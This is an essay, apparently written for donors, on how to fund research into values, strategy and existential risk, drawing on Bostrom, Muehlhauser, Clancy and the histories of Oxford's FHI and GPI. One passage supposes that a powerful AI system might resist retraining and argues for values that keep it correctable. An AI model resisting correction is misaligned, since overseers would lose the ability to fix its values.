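The main difficulty is that nobody knows where a field is on its curve, and progress is slow at both ends. Slow progress in ethics could mean that the subject is still young and will speed up, or that the remaining questions are intractable, and these explanations call for opposite funding decisions. In a similar dispute about strategy, a commenter named Max thought that researchers had almost exhausted the crucial considerations (ideas that could overturn the case for a whole line of work) that they could reliably find. Rozendal and colleagues pointed to past successes, such as the realisation that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. Max replied that they could prove him wrong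 by producing valuable results within a few years, and I think funders could fairly apply the same test.

### Whether values are settled enough

Rozendal and colleagues recommend strategy research when a community knows roughly what it wants, is unlikely to change its mind and does not yet know how to get it. They thought people working on existential risk were in this position. But "reduce existential risk" is easy to agree on partly because it leaves open what counts as losing the future's value. A donor who counts only people alive today, one who puts F at 10% and one who puts it at −10% would want to spend the same budget very differently.

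In the example above, suppose there is a 40% chance that further reflection will change the goal and make the strategy research useless. The figure for strategy then falls from 0.25 to 0.15, which is still above the 0.09 for values. But if values research has reached only 50% of what it can offer, its figure is 0.25 and it should come first. The case for strategy research therefore depends heavily on the assumption that values are nearly settled, and the disagreements over F are good evidence against that assumption.

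Some strategy research can go ahead anyway, because people with different values often share intermediate goals. Nearly all of them would want to know how to prevent a small group from seizing power. But how to divide money between survival and better futures depends on which values one holds.

Rozendal and colleagues accept that the case for acting on a best guess gets stronger as a dangerous event becomes more likely to happen soon. They are reluctant to assume short timelines, because rushed measures such as raising the alarm without nuance can do lasting harm. That is a good reason to choose quick measures carefully, but not to wait for a strategy that would come too late.

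### Philosophy with a deadline

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline", Bostrom proposed a way to decide which questions can wait. He argued that a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been, so the discovery's value is the value of having that information sooner. This may be small even if the information is important. Someone who solves a famous problem may do the world little good if someone else would soon have solved it.

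Bostrom expected superintelligent AI, or even people with moderately enhanced intelligence, to be better than today's thinkers at fundamental questions in science and philosophy. He concluded that some of the best minds should leave those questions to these successors and work on making sure the successors come to exist. In a footnote, he added that he was talking only about where some extra talent should go, and didn't want everyone to give up pure mathematics or philosophy.

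In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, a response to Bostrom's book, the mathematician Haggstrom (2014) called this view "wise and balanced" but noticed a puzzle. Bostrom values work by how much sooner it makes a result arrive. Two groups once announced proofs of the same mathematical conjecture on the same day. If the proof would have taken another ten years without them, together they brought it forward by a decade. Yet by Bostrom's measure each group's work was worthless, because the other group had the proof too. The puzzle causes little trouble for a funder, who has to decide in advance. If the other group has a 50% chance of success, a group that succeeds brings the proof forward by five years in expectation.

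A commenter on Haggstrom's post raised the more practical problem that people seldom know when they will need a result. Google's search engine relied on a theorem about a century old, which could have come 50 years later without harm, but not 200 years later. Haggstrom agreed that such judgements are extremely hard, but replied that researchers have to set priorities under uncertainty anyway. The difficulty is smaller for questions tied to a decision that people can already foresee. The answer to such a question is urgent if people will otherwise make a choice they cannot undo.

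### Three questions that might wait

One question in population ethics is whether it is good to create happy people. The largest decisions that depend on the answer, such as how many people should live in other galaxies, are a long way off, but extinction would leave nobody to make them. A donor who wants to postpone the question therefore has some reason to help prevent extinction, although Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubted that future decision-makers would choose well. The donor also needs some view of population ethics now to decide how much to spend on prevention, but another year of work is unlikely to settle such an old dispute. Finding out which grants look good on several of the competing theories would be more useful, and new work on the theories themselves can mostly wait.

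The moral status of AI systems is more urgent. If some systems can suffer, they will suffer while research is delayed, and no later discovery can undo that. Governments may also make lasting decisions about whether such systems are property or can vote. Bostrom lists the moral status of digital minds among the subjects of his recent work, which fits his rule. People can make these decisions without a complete theory of consciousness, but they need to know what would count as evidence, which precautions take little money or effort, and which legal commitments to avoid for now.

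Of the three questions, which values to give AI systems has the strongest claim on a short-term research budget because it has the earliest deadline. Developers are already choosing these values. They can correct a mistake by retraining a model, but perhaps not once a system is powerful enough to resist. Researchers don't have to work out all of morality before then, but failing to make a particular sort of progress by a deadline could still lead to unacceptable outcomes, as a participant in the online discussion *Wei Dai's Shortform* argued. The most urgent task is probably to find values that leave people able to correct the system later.

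### If later thinkers answer badly

Bostrom's advice assumes that future people or machines will be better able to answer the questions we leave to them. They may be more intelligent and still do worse, because a dictator does not want to hear the answer or because the machines were trained to have bad values. Suppose people today would get a question right 40% of the time, while their successors would get it right 80% of the time if society stays open and 20% of the time if it does not. Waiting is then better only if the chance that society stays open is above one third. A donor who postpones many questions therefore has an extra reason to fund work to prevent seizures of power.

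Some questions may be impossible to leave entirely to AI. *Long reflection reading list*, a collection of readings on how humanity might settle its values, includes a scenario in which people consult a superintelligent adviser programmed to be neutral about values. Even this adviser must already have some method for doing philosophy. Someone has to choose that method, or accept whatever method training produces, before the adviser can help with other questions. Research on how to judge philosophical reasoning should therefore come before research on the questions that people hope to leave to AI. A participant in another online discussion, *Eli's shortform feed*, complained that philosophers had hardly considered how AI would affect the way philosophy is done, for better or worse.

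One reader in *Superintelligence 29*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, concluded, contrary to Bostrom, that an ideal world would slow science down until philosophy caught up. The reader argued that the book's hardest problems are about value and that philosophy lags behind the sciences. A donor with $10 million can't slow science down, but can pay for philosophical work on the few questions where that lag is dangerous.

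Another risk is that nobody may notice when a postponed question becomes urgent. The same reading group discussed a remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. One participant pointed out that overpopulation on Mars would be easy to see coming, whereas the moment safety research becomes possible might be hard to recognise and might come too late. The participant suggested agreeing in advance on a sign that work should begin, such as an AI system passing a particular test. A donor could do the same for moral status, for instance by promising to fund research on it as soon as a legislature starts to debate rights for AI systems.

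### How much an answer is worth

Suppose a donor can spend the whole budget on option A, which is worth either 10 or 0 with even odds, or on option B, which is worth 4 either way. Without more information, the donor should choose A, with an expected value of 5. If the donor knew A's value before choosing, they would choose A when it is worth 10 and B when A is worth 0, for an expected value of 7.

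If research uses a share *c* of the budget and the good done is proportional to what is left, a donor who gains certain knowledge gets 7(1 − *c*), compared with 5 without research. Certain knowledge is therefore worth up to 2/7 of the budget, or about 29%. If there is only a 30% chance that it arrives before the money has to be spent, the expected value before subtracting the cost of research is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.6. The donor should then spend at most 0.6/5.6 of the budget on research, or about 11%.

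Research on values never produces certainty. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, it is worth spending up to 17% of the budget on it when it is sure to arrive in time, and about 6% when it has a 30% chance of arriving in time. If it is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because a finding against A would still leave a 40% chance that A is worth 10. A's expected value would then be 4, the same as B's, so the donor would have no reason to switch.

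The donor should also pay less for an answer that takes time to arrive. If certain knowledge takes three years, the hazard is 10% a year and investments earn 5%, the most the donor should pay falls from 29% to about 15%.

Research is worth more if other people will act on it. Suppose other donors hold $90 million, face the same choice and would follow the findings. Spending the donor's entire $10 million on research raises the expected good from 500 units (100 × 5) to 630 (90 × 7). If the research has only a 30% chance of arriving in time, the expected good is still 504 units. A small donor can therefore reasonably spend everything on research, provided that the larger donors would change their plans.

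### What one funder said could change its giving

A large funder's published list of research questions is some evidence of which answers would be used. Muehlhauser (2017) wrote such a list for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*. He left out other fundamental questions partly because he thought they had too little potential to affect the funder's decisions.

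The first group of questions is about how to compare causes. Open Philanthropy was funding criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and work on the risks of advanced AI, and compared them largely by intuition. For narrower comparisons, GiveWell asked each staff member how many years of higher income were worth a year of healthy life, and how many years of healthy life were worth preventing a young child's death. It then used the median answers. Better answers could move money between charities that save lives and charities that raise incomes. Muehlhauser also wanted ways to compare small, hard-to-measure reductions in catastrophic risk with other grants, as the donor with $10 million must.

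A second group is about uncertainty. Muehlhauser was comfortable with maximising expected value for a fair coin, but less sure how to handle a guess about when transformative AI will arrive, or an 85% chance that chimpanzees are conscious when he was unclear what "conscious" meant. His extreme case is a stranger who promises to benefit trillions of beings in return for five dollars. Even if the promise is 99.99999% likely to be false, paying would benefit at least 100,000 beings in expectation. A method that rules out this bargain might also rule out some grants to reduce very small risks of extinction.

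The list also includes moral status, meaning which beings matter morally and how much. Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals depends on the view that at least some animals matter morally. This work resembles option A because it may do a great deal of good or almost none, depending on whether and how much those animals matter. Muehlhauser was writing a report on moral status but did not expect it to settle the question.

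Open Philanthropy dealt with such doubts by putting substantial money behind every worldview it found highly plausible, and Muehlhauser asked for a more principled way to do this. Spreading money this way can make research more valuable. A funder that would otherwise split its budget evenly between A and B expects 4.5 units, so it could pay up to 36% of the budget for certain knowledge.

The remaining questions concern coordination between donors. If Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap, each has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to pay. Muehlhauser reported that an economist thought academics had done little or no research on this problem. It looks like a good one to study when time is short, because donors face it every year and could apply a better rule immediately.

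A list of questions that might change a funder's mind does not show that answering any of them has done so. We can also learn little from it about other funders, or about what Coefficient Giving would find useful today.

### Whether funding science still pays

Muehlhauser also asked how to value different kinds of scientific research. Clancy took up part of this question as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), he asked whether speeding up science does more good than harm, since science makes people richer and healthier but may also make it easier to engineer deadly viruses.

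He compared the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. By his estimates, a year of science raises everyone's income by 0.25% from then on and accounts for a little over half of a normal year's gain in life expectancy. These benefits take about 74 years to reach the average person. On the other side, a year of science brings forward by one year a period of greater biological danger, which he expected to begin in about 2038. (He calls this "the time of perils", but does not assume that it will end soon.)

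For the size of the danger he used a tournament in which up to 89 superforecasters, people with good records in forecasting contests, exchanged arguments with 14 biosecurity experts. He measured the good done by a dollar spent on science against giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year:

| | No new danger | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in each person's yearly risk of death | 0 | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
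| Yearly risk of extinction | 0 | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Good done per dollar, simple model | 331 | 326 | 239 |
| Good done per dollar, more realistic health model | 69 | 68 | 48 |

The last two rows leave out extinction. Without it, science is worth funding under both forecasts, and would stop being so only if the yearly risk of death rose by about 0.13 to 0.15 percentage points. The simple model counts the welfare of people who are never born the same way as welfare lost through early death. The more realistic model keeps the number of births fixed and assumes that health gains slow over time, so only part of the difference between the models comes from ethics. The choice of forecast doesn't change the decision in either model, so a donor who ignores the long-run future would gain nothing here from finding out which forecast is right.

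The choice of forecast matters once extinction is considered. Clancy asked how valuable the future after past trends stop holding would have to be for pausing science to be the better choice. Under the superforecasters' figures, it would have to be worth about 19,000 to 91,000 years of the world's present welfare. Under the experts' figures, 95 to 470 years would be enough. Most people who expect humanity to last would accept that the future is worth what the experts' figures require, and many longtermists would accept that it is worth what the superforecasters' figures require.

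Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are right. The forecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of extinction. People who worried most about AI also gave higher odds of disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. In an earlier study, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, when apparently only one happened. All of this is weak evidence about extinction, because predicting other people's opinions is a different skill from predicting catastrophes, and a single attack is little to judge by.

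Even if the experts are right, faster science might not raise the risk of extinction. The dangerous knowledge may already be public, in which case stopping science now would lose the benefits without delaying the danger. Or faster science might produce defences sooner and so shorten the dangerous period. Clancy gives each possibility about a 50% chance, which leaves roughly a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5) that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate aims, with somewhat more weight on faster science. His preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science does about 60 times as much good as a dollar given to the person earning $50,000.

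A longtermist can't dismiss the 6% so easily. With Clancy's probabilities and his more realistic model, the harm in those cases outweighs the ordinary benefits of science if the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present world welfare. But his figures also imply a 6% chance of the opposite case, in which the experts are right and faster science shortens the danger. The answer then depends mainly on which of these two unlikely cases has more at stake, and Clancy does not estimate that. Research on whether faster biology would help defences or weapons more could therefore change a longtermist's decision, while more precise estimates of the effect on income would not.

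Short AI timelines weaken the case for funding science in general. Clancy assumed a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply, mostly because of AI. At that rate, there is a 22% chance that they still apply after 74 years, when the benefits arrive. If the yearly chance is 6.7%, as it would be for someone whose median date is ten years away, this falls to 0.6%. The chance that past trends still apply when the biological danger begins, after 15 years, falls only from 74% to 35%. A donor with such timelines should not rely on the figure of 60. The science most worth funding would be work that could help within a few years, such as better defences against pandemics.

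## The case for and against funding academic work on existential choices

Universities employ many of the people best trained to answer questions like Muehlhauser's, and some donors have paid them to do so. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which ran at the University of Oxford from 2018 to 2025, tried to build an academic field around such questions. In its research agenda, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues ask whether humanity's continued existence is good in expectation, and how good a life must be before adding it improves the world. They also ask how to divide money among preventing catastrophes, limiting their damage and other social investments.

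Academics in this field also study how to act on tiny probabilities with vast stakes. Suppose a donor who can save 2,000 people for certain is offered a trade that multiplies the number of people by 100 and the chance of success by 0.9. The trade raises the expected number saved ninetyfold, and so does every later trade on the same terms. After 200 trades, the donor has less than one chance in a billion of saving anyone. Stopping earlier seems sensible, but the donor then has to explain why one trade is bad when the one before it was good. Philosophers call the willingness to keep trading "fanaticism". At GPI, Hayden Wilkinson wrote a defence of fanaticism, and Jacob Barrett wrote *In Defence of Moderation*.

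### Why a donor might pay universities

Supporters of funding academic work usually argue that peer review makes results more reliable by finding errors, and that governments and other donors take results more seriously when they come from a university. They add that paid posts keep able people working on the subject, and that teaching spreads the ideas to students who go on to other careers. These claims are plausible, but most of the evidence for them is thin, and some of the benefits take decades to appear.

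Errors in an argument matter most when the probability it estimates is small. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of another Oxford institute (FHI), describes Sandberg's work on this problem with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand. They pointed out that the chance of a mistake in an argument can exceed the probability the argument is meant to estimate. Suppose a safety study puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If one such study in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the risk in those cases is one in 10,000, a reader should put the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the published figure. Halving the rate of mistakes would nearly halve that estimate.

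Journal referees don't always find mistakes. Bostrom's claim about the value of cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point appeared in *Global Policy* in 2013, and academic debate exposed the problem with it only in 2024, when *Ethics* published Thorstad's criticism. Still, a careful referee might have caught the small slips in the supplement and the note on AI timelines that Forethought published outside the journals.

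Publication is also slow. GPI's report on 2020–21 lists eight new working papers, one of them already a book chapter. Of the other seven, three took two or three years to reach a journal. When the institute closed in 2025, one was still forthcoming and three were still working papers. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which Greaves and MacAskill were circulating by 2019, came out in an academic book in 2025. Anyone could read these papers in the meantime, so a donor could use the ideas at once, but without a journal having reviewed them. A donor can also pay for checking directly. GiveWell commissioned a review of discount rates, which outside evaluators then assessed.

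Academic standing seems to have helped FHI's researchers reach policymakers. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015, several of his colleagues presented their work to the British parliament, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* in a 2021 speech to the UN General Assembly. None of this shows that a government spent more on prevention. Bostrom's briefing and Johnson's speech came ten and sixteen years after FHI opened, and both followed popular books. MIRI, which had no university backing, also reached members of the US Congress with a popular book.

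GPI's agenda makes the stronger claim that a wide base of academic research is a prerequisite for widespread use of evidence and reason in setting priorities. But it also reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had made about 1,000 grants worth more than $1.1 billion since 2012, while academics had yet to explore many of effective altruism's ideas. At least one very large donor therefore did not need a wide base of academic research before acting, though governments may be harder to persuade without one.

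There is better evidence that academic posts develop able people. FHI gave young researchers two years to explore, and its alumni now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. One of them, Jan Leike, helped create a training method used for every major language model. GPI placed 14 of its trainee economists at universities such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. Some of these people would have had similar careers anyway, and those at good universities may no longer study existential choices. But a post can produce useful research within two or three years, much sooner than most of the other benefits.

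Teaching is the slowest route. Open Philanthropy paid for a course on existential risk at Princeton, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Existential Risk Course Development*, but its students may need ten or twenty years to reach jobs in which they control large budgets. GPI described its goal as some fifty years away. It had no agreed measures of progress beyond crude ones such as the number of papers published, and it suspended a project to design better ones when its research manager resigned.

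The table gives the chance that a benefit arrives before extinction or advanced AI, if work that arrives afterwards is worthless:

| Delay | Extinction risk of 1% a year | Median AI date in ten years | Median AI date in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (a typical journal article) | 97% | 81% | 50% |
| 6 years (*The Case for Strong Longtermism*) | 94% | 66% | 25% |
| 16 years (from FHI's opening to Johnson's speech) | 85% | 33% | 2% |
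| 50 years (GPI's goal) | 61% | 3% | almost 0% |

A donor whose median date for AI is three years away should give almost no weight to teaching, and should fund academic work only if a working paper could change someone's decision soon. A donor who expects AI to take longer, or who expects a surviving civilisation to keep arguing about values, has much more reason to fund work whose benefits come slowly.

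### Institutes, chairs and time off teaching

In *When is Philosophy Worth Funding?*, Chappell compares ways a donor could fund philosophy. A research institute costs many millions of dollars. It can hire people to work on its mission, whereas an ordinary department lets its members study what they like. It also gives young philosophers jobs in a terrible market and brings together people who learn from one another. An endowed chair, a professorship paid for permanently out of a gift, typically costs $2 million to $5 million. But the department may appoint someone it would have hired anyway, in which case the gift merely enriches the university. Release from teaching is the cheapest option. Chappell's university would charge about $17,000 to free him from one course.

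A donor with $10 million could endow two to five chairs or buy nearly 600 course releases. Someone who expects early extinction should avoid the chairs. If a $5 million gift pays out 4% a year, it provides $200,000 a year for as long as the university exists. The expected total payout is $20 million if the extinction risk is 1% a year, but $2 million if the risk is 10% a year, which is less than half of what the donor gave.

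Chappell suspects that donors favour institutes too much. He expects the best willing academic from all the other universities to do better work than the next person hired by an institute that already has several researchers. He declares an interest, since he is an academic of this kind and has had little luck getting grants for his main project, and he invites readers to discount his opinion.

The argument is a comparison of how good the researchers are, but a donor also needs to know how much extra research each grant buys. Chappell acknowledges that academics with permanent jobs can do the same research without a grant, only more slowly. Suppose four courses take up half of an academic's working year. Releasing the academic from one course frees an eighth of a year, so a full year of research requires eight releases, which cost $136,000. If a junior post at an institute costs $100,000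 a year, the academic has to be 1.36 times as productive to be equally good value, which the best academic outside the institutes may well be. But if the junior researcher would otherwise leave the field, the post could also make decades of later work possible, which matters a lot to a donor with long timelines but little to one with short timelines.

Chappell also thinks donors undervalue general ethical theory compared with work on particular problems such as AI safety. He expects a more appealing account of utilitarian ideas could do a lot of good, because the theory people hold affects how important helping others feels to them. One commenter doubted that any new argument for utilitarianism would change key decision-makers' minds. The commenter wanted more "translational philosophy", which would work out how existing policies and decision tools could take better account of everyone's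 interests.

Another reply argued that philosophers should do work people can apply immediately if AI timelines are short, but that general ideas have time to spread if timelines are long. Another view in the discussion was that some foundational questions about AI are urgent even on short timelines. This view is compatible with favouring applied work in most cases. For example, someone has to decide how AI systems should judge philosophical arguments before people rely on them for philosophy, whereas a new defence of utilitarianism doesn't have to be ready by then.

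### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with enough money for about three years. It aimed to find important questions that other academics neglected, show that progress was possible, and hand each subject on once it was established. Until 2016, about 60% of its money came from an Oxford school funded by the entrepreneur James Martin, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors.

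Sandberg reports that FHI had only three paid researchers besides its director in its early years, yet produced 40 journal papers and five books in its first 20 months. Some of its work served mainly to satisfy grant conditions. For example, it studied the ethics of human enhancement for a European Union project and, later, risk models for Amlin. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than large sums.

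FHI's most influential work, *Superintelligence*, was partly an accident. It grew out of the AI chapter of a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. More money followed, including £1.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The institute grew to about 40 staff. Its AI governance team became an independent organisation in 2021, and its administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh became the first executive director of a similar centre at Cambridge.

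FHI clearly helped to make existential risk and AI safety respectable subjects. Sandberg accepts that it was often not the only early group and that outside associates did much of the work to build these fields. Nobody can therefore say how much later the fields would have developed without FHI. It is even harder to tell whether the institute made extinction less likely. Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Sam Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Altman went on to run OpenAI, one of the companies whose work many pessimists fear most.

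FHI closed gradually after the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* notes that the faculty never made its reasons public. FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy. They once counted 308 emails to get a small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Early in the pandemic, a forecasting team could not expand because accepting a donor's money through the university would have been too difficult.

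Others put much of the blame on FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh said FHI had constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In January 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. He apologised, and the university suspended him while it investigated. The university concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

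Oxford closed FHI in April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part in the decision. Sandberg admits FHI neglected university politics. The faculty also wanted papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that might improve the world. A donor who wants academic standing without academic constraints can expect the same conflict. Much of the £13.3 million was never spent, so a donor would do well to release money in stages and to get the university's agreement on hiring before giving any.

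### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI fitted into Oxford more easily than FHI. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to understand. It began with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to an online encyclopedia entry, *Global Priorities Institute*. By late 2021 it had 15 full-time researchers. It gave priority to projects that its staff thought ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce, which is the right test for a donor who wants to pay only for work that would not otherwise be done.

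The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) put a lot of effort into recruiting other academics. In the year to late 2021, 118 philosophers and 61 economists from elsewhere took part in its workshops, and 48 of them presented research. Of the 33 chapters planned for its book *Essays on Longtermism*, 29 had outside authors. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credits her predecessor, Greaves, with creating a community of philosophers and economists interested in the subject. The workshop and chapter figures show that academics were interested, but GPI had no good measure of whether their work affected donors.

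GPI also paid for criticism of its field's central claim, that preventing extinction has astronomical value. It employed Thorstad and listed his challenge to that claim, *High risk, low reward*, among its own papers. Gustav Alexandrie of GPI and the economist Maya Eden reached a similarly sceptical result in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models*. Thorstad's papers are good evidence that GPI's researchers could disagree with the people who paid them, even though the institute was close to effective altruism. GPI's main known funder also paid for efforts to prevent extinction, and the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism shared offices with both Oxford institutes and sometimes gave them grants, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023).

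It is much less clear that the papers changed how anyone spent money. Thorstad saw a need to do more than publish. In *Reflective Altruism*, an appeal for funds on Manifund, he explained that he had started a blog to improve the effective altruism movement through academic research. Web hosting cost him about $250 a year. If a paper has taken years of a researcher's salary, spending a little more to bring it to donors' attention is probably one of the best uses of money in the field.

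GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page gives no reason, so donors can learn less from its closure than from FHI's. They can at least conclude that an institute can close despite good relations with other academics and a respectable publication record.

### Independent bodies and present funders

Some of the same people now publish through independent organisations. MacAskill was on GPI's staff and Trammell was an affiliate, and both wrote the model of Surviving and Flourishing for Forethought. Independent organisations can hire without a faculty's permission and publish work as soon as it is ready. Forethought's note comparing AI dates appeared in January 2026 and relied on two authors' guesses. Few journals would have accepted it, and a three-year delay would have pushed publication past the end of 2027, the earliest date it discussed.

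Independent researchers work faster, but they usually depend on a few donors who share many of their assumptions, and no referee has to approve their work. They may also have to study whatever is in demand. Rethink Priorities, which had 72 permanent staff at the end of 2023, spent 11% of its resources that year on its Worldview Investigations team, which studies fundamental questions about priorities. It spent more than twice as much on AI, and even more on animal welfare.

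Coefficient Giving has been the largest visible funder of academic work on these questions. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it made four grants to GPI between 2021 and October 2023, totaling about $11.2 million. One of them, a four-year grant from 2021, was planned to run into 2025. Longview Philanthropy and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund have made smaller grants, and both have helped pay for Chappell's time.

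Both Oxford institutes have closed, so much of the scholarship in 2026 depends on ordinary university salaries. Ord, for instance, moved to the Oxford Martin School, where he works on AI governance. These salaries keep some research going at no cost to donors, but academics have to fit it around teaching and their departments' priorities. A donor who wants results soon could start with former staff of the two institutes, who need no training. A grant could go through whichever employer can sign a contract first.
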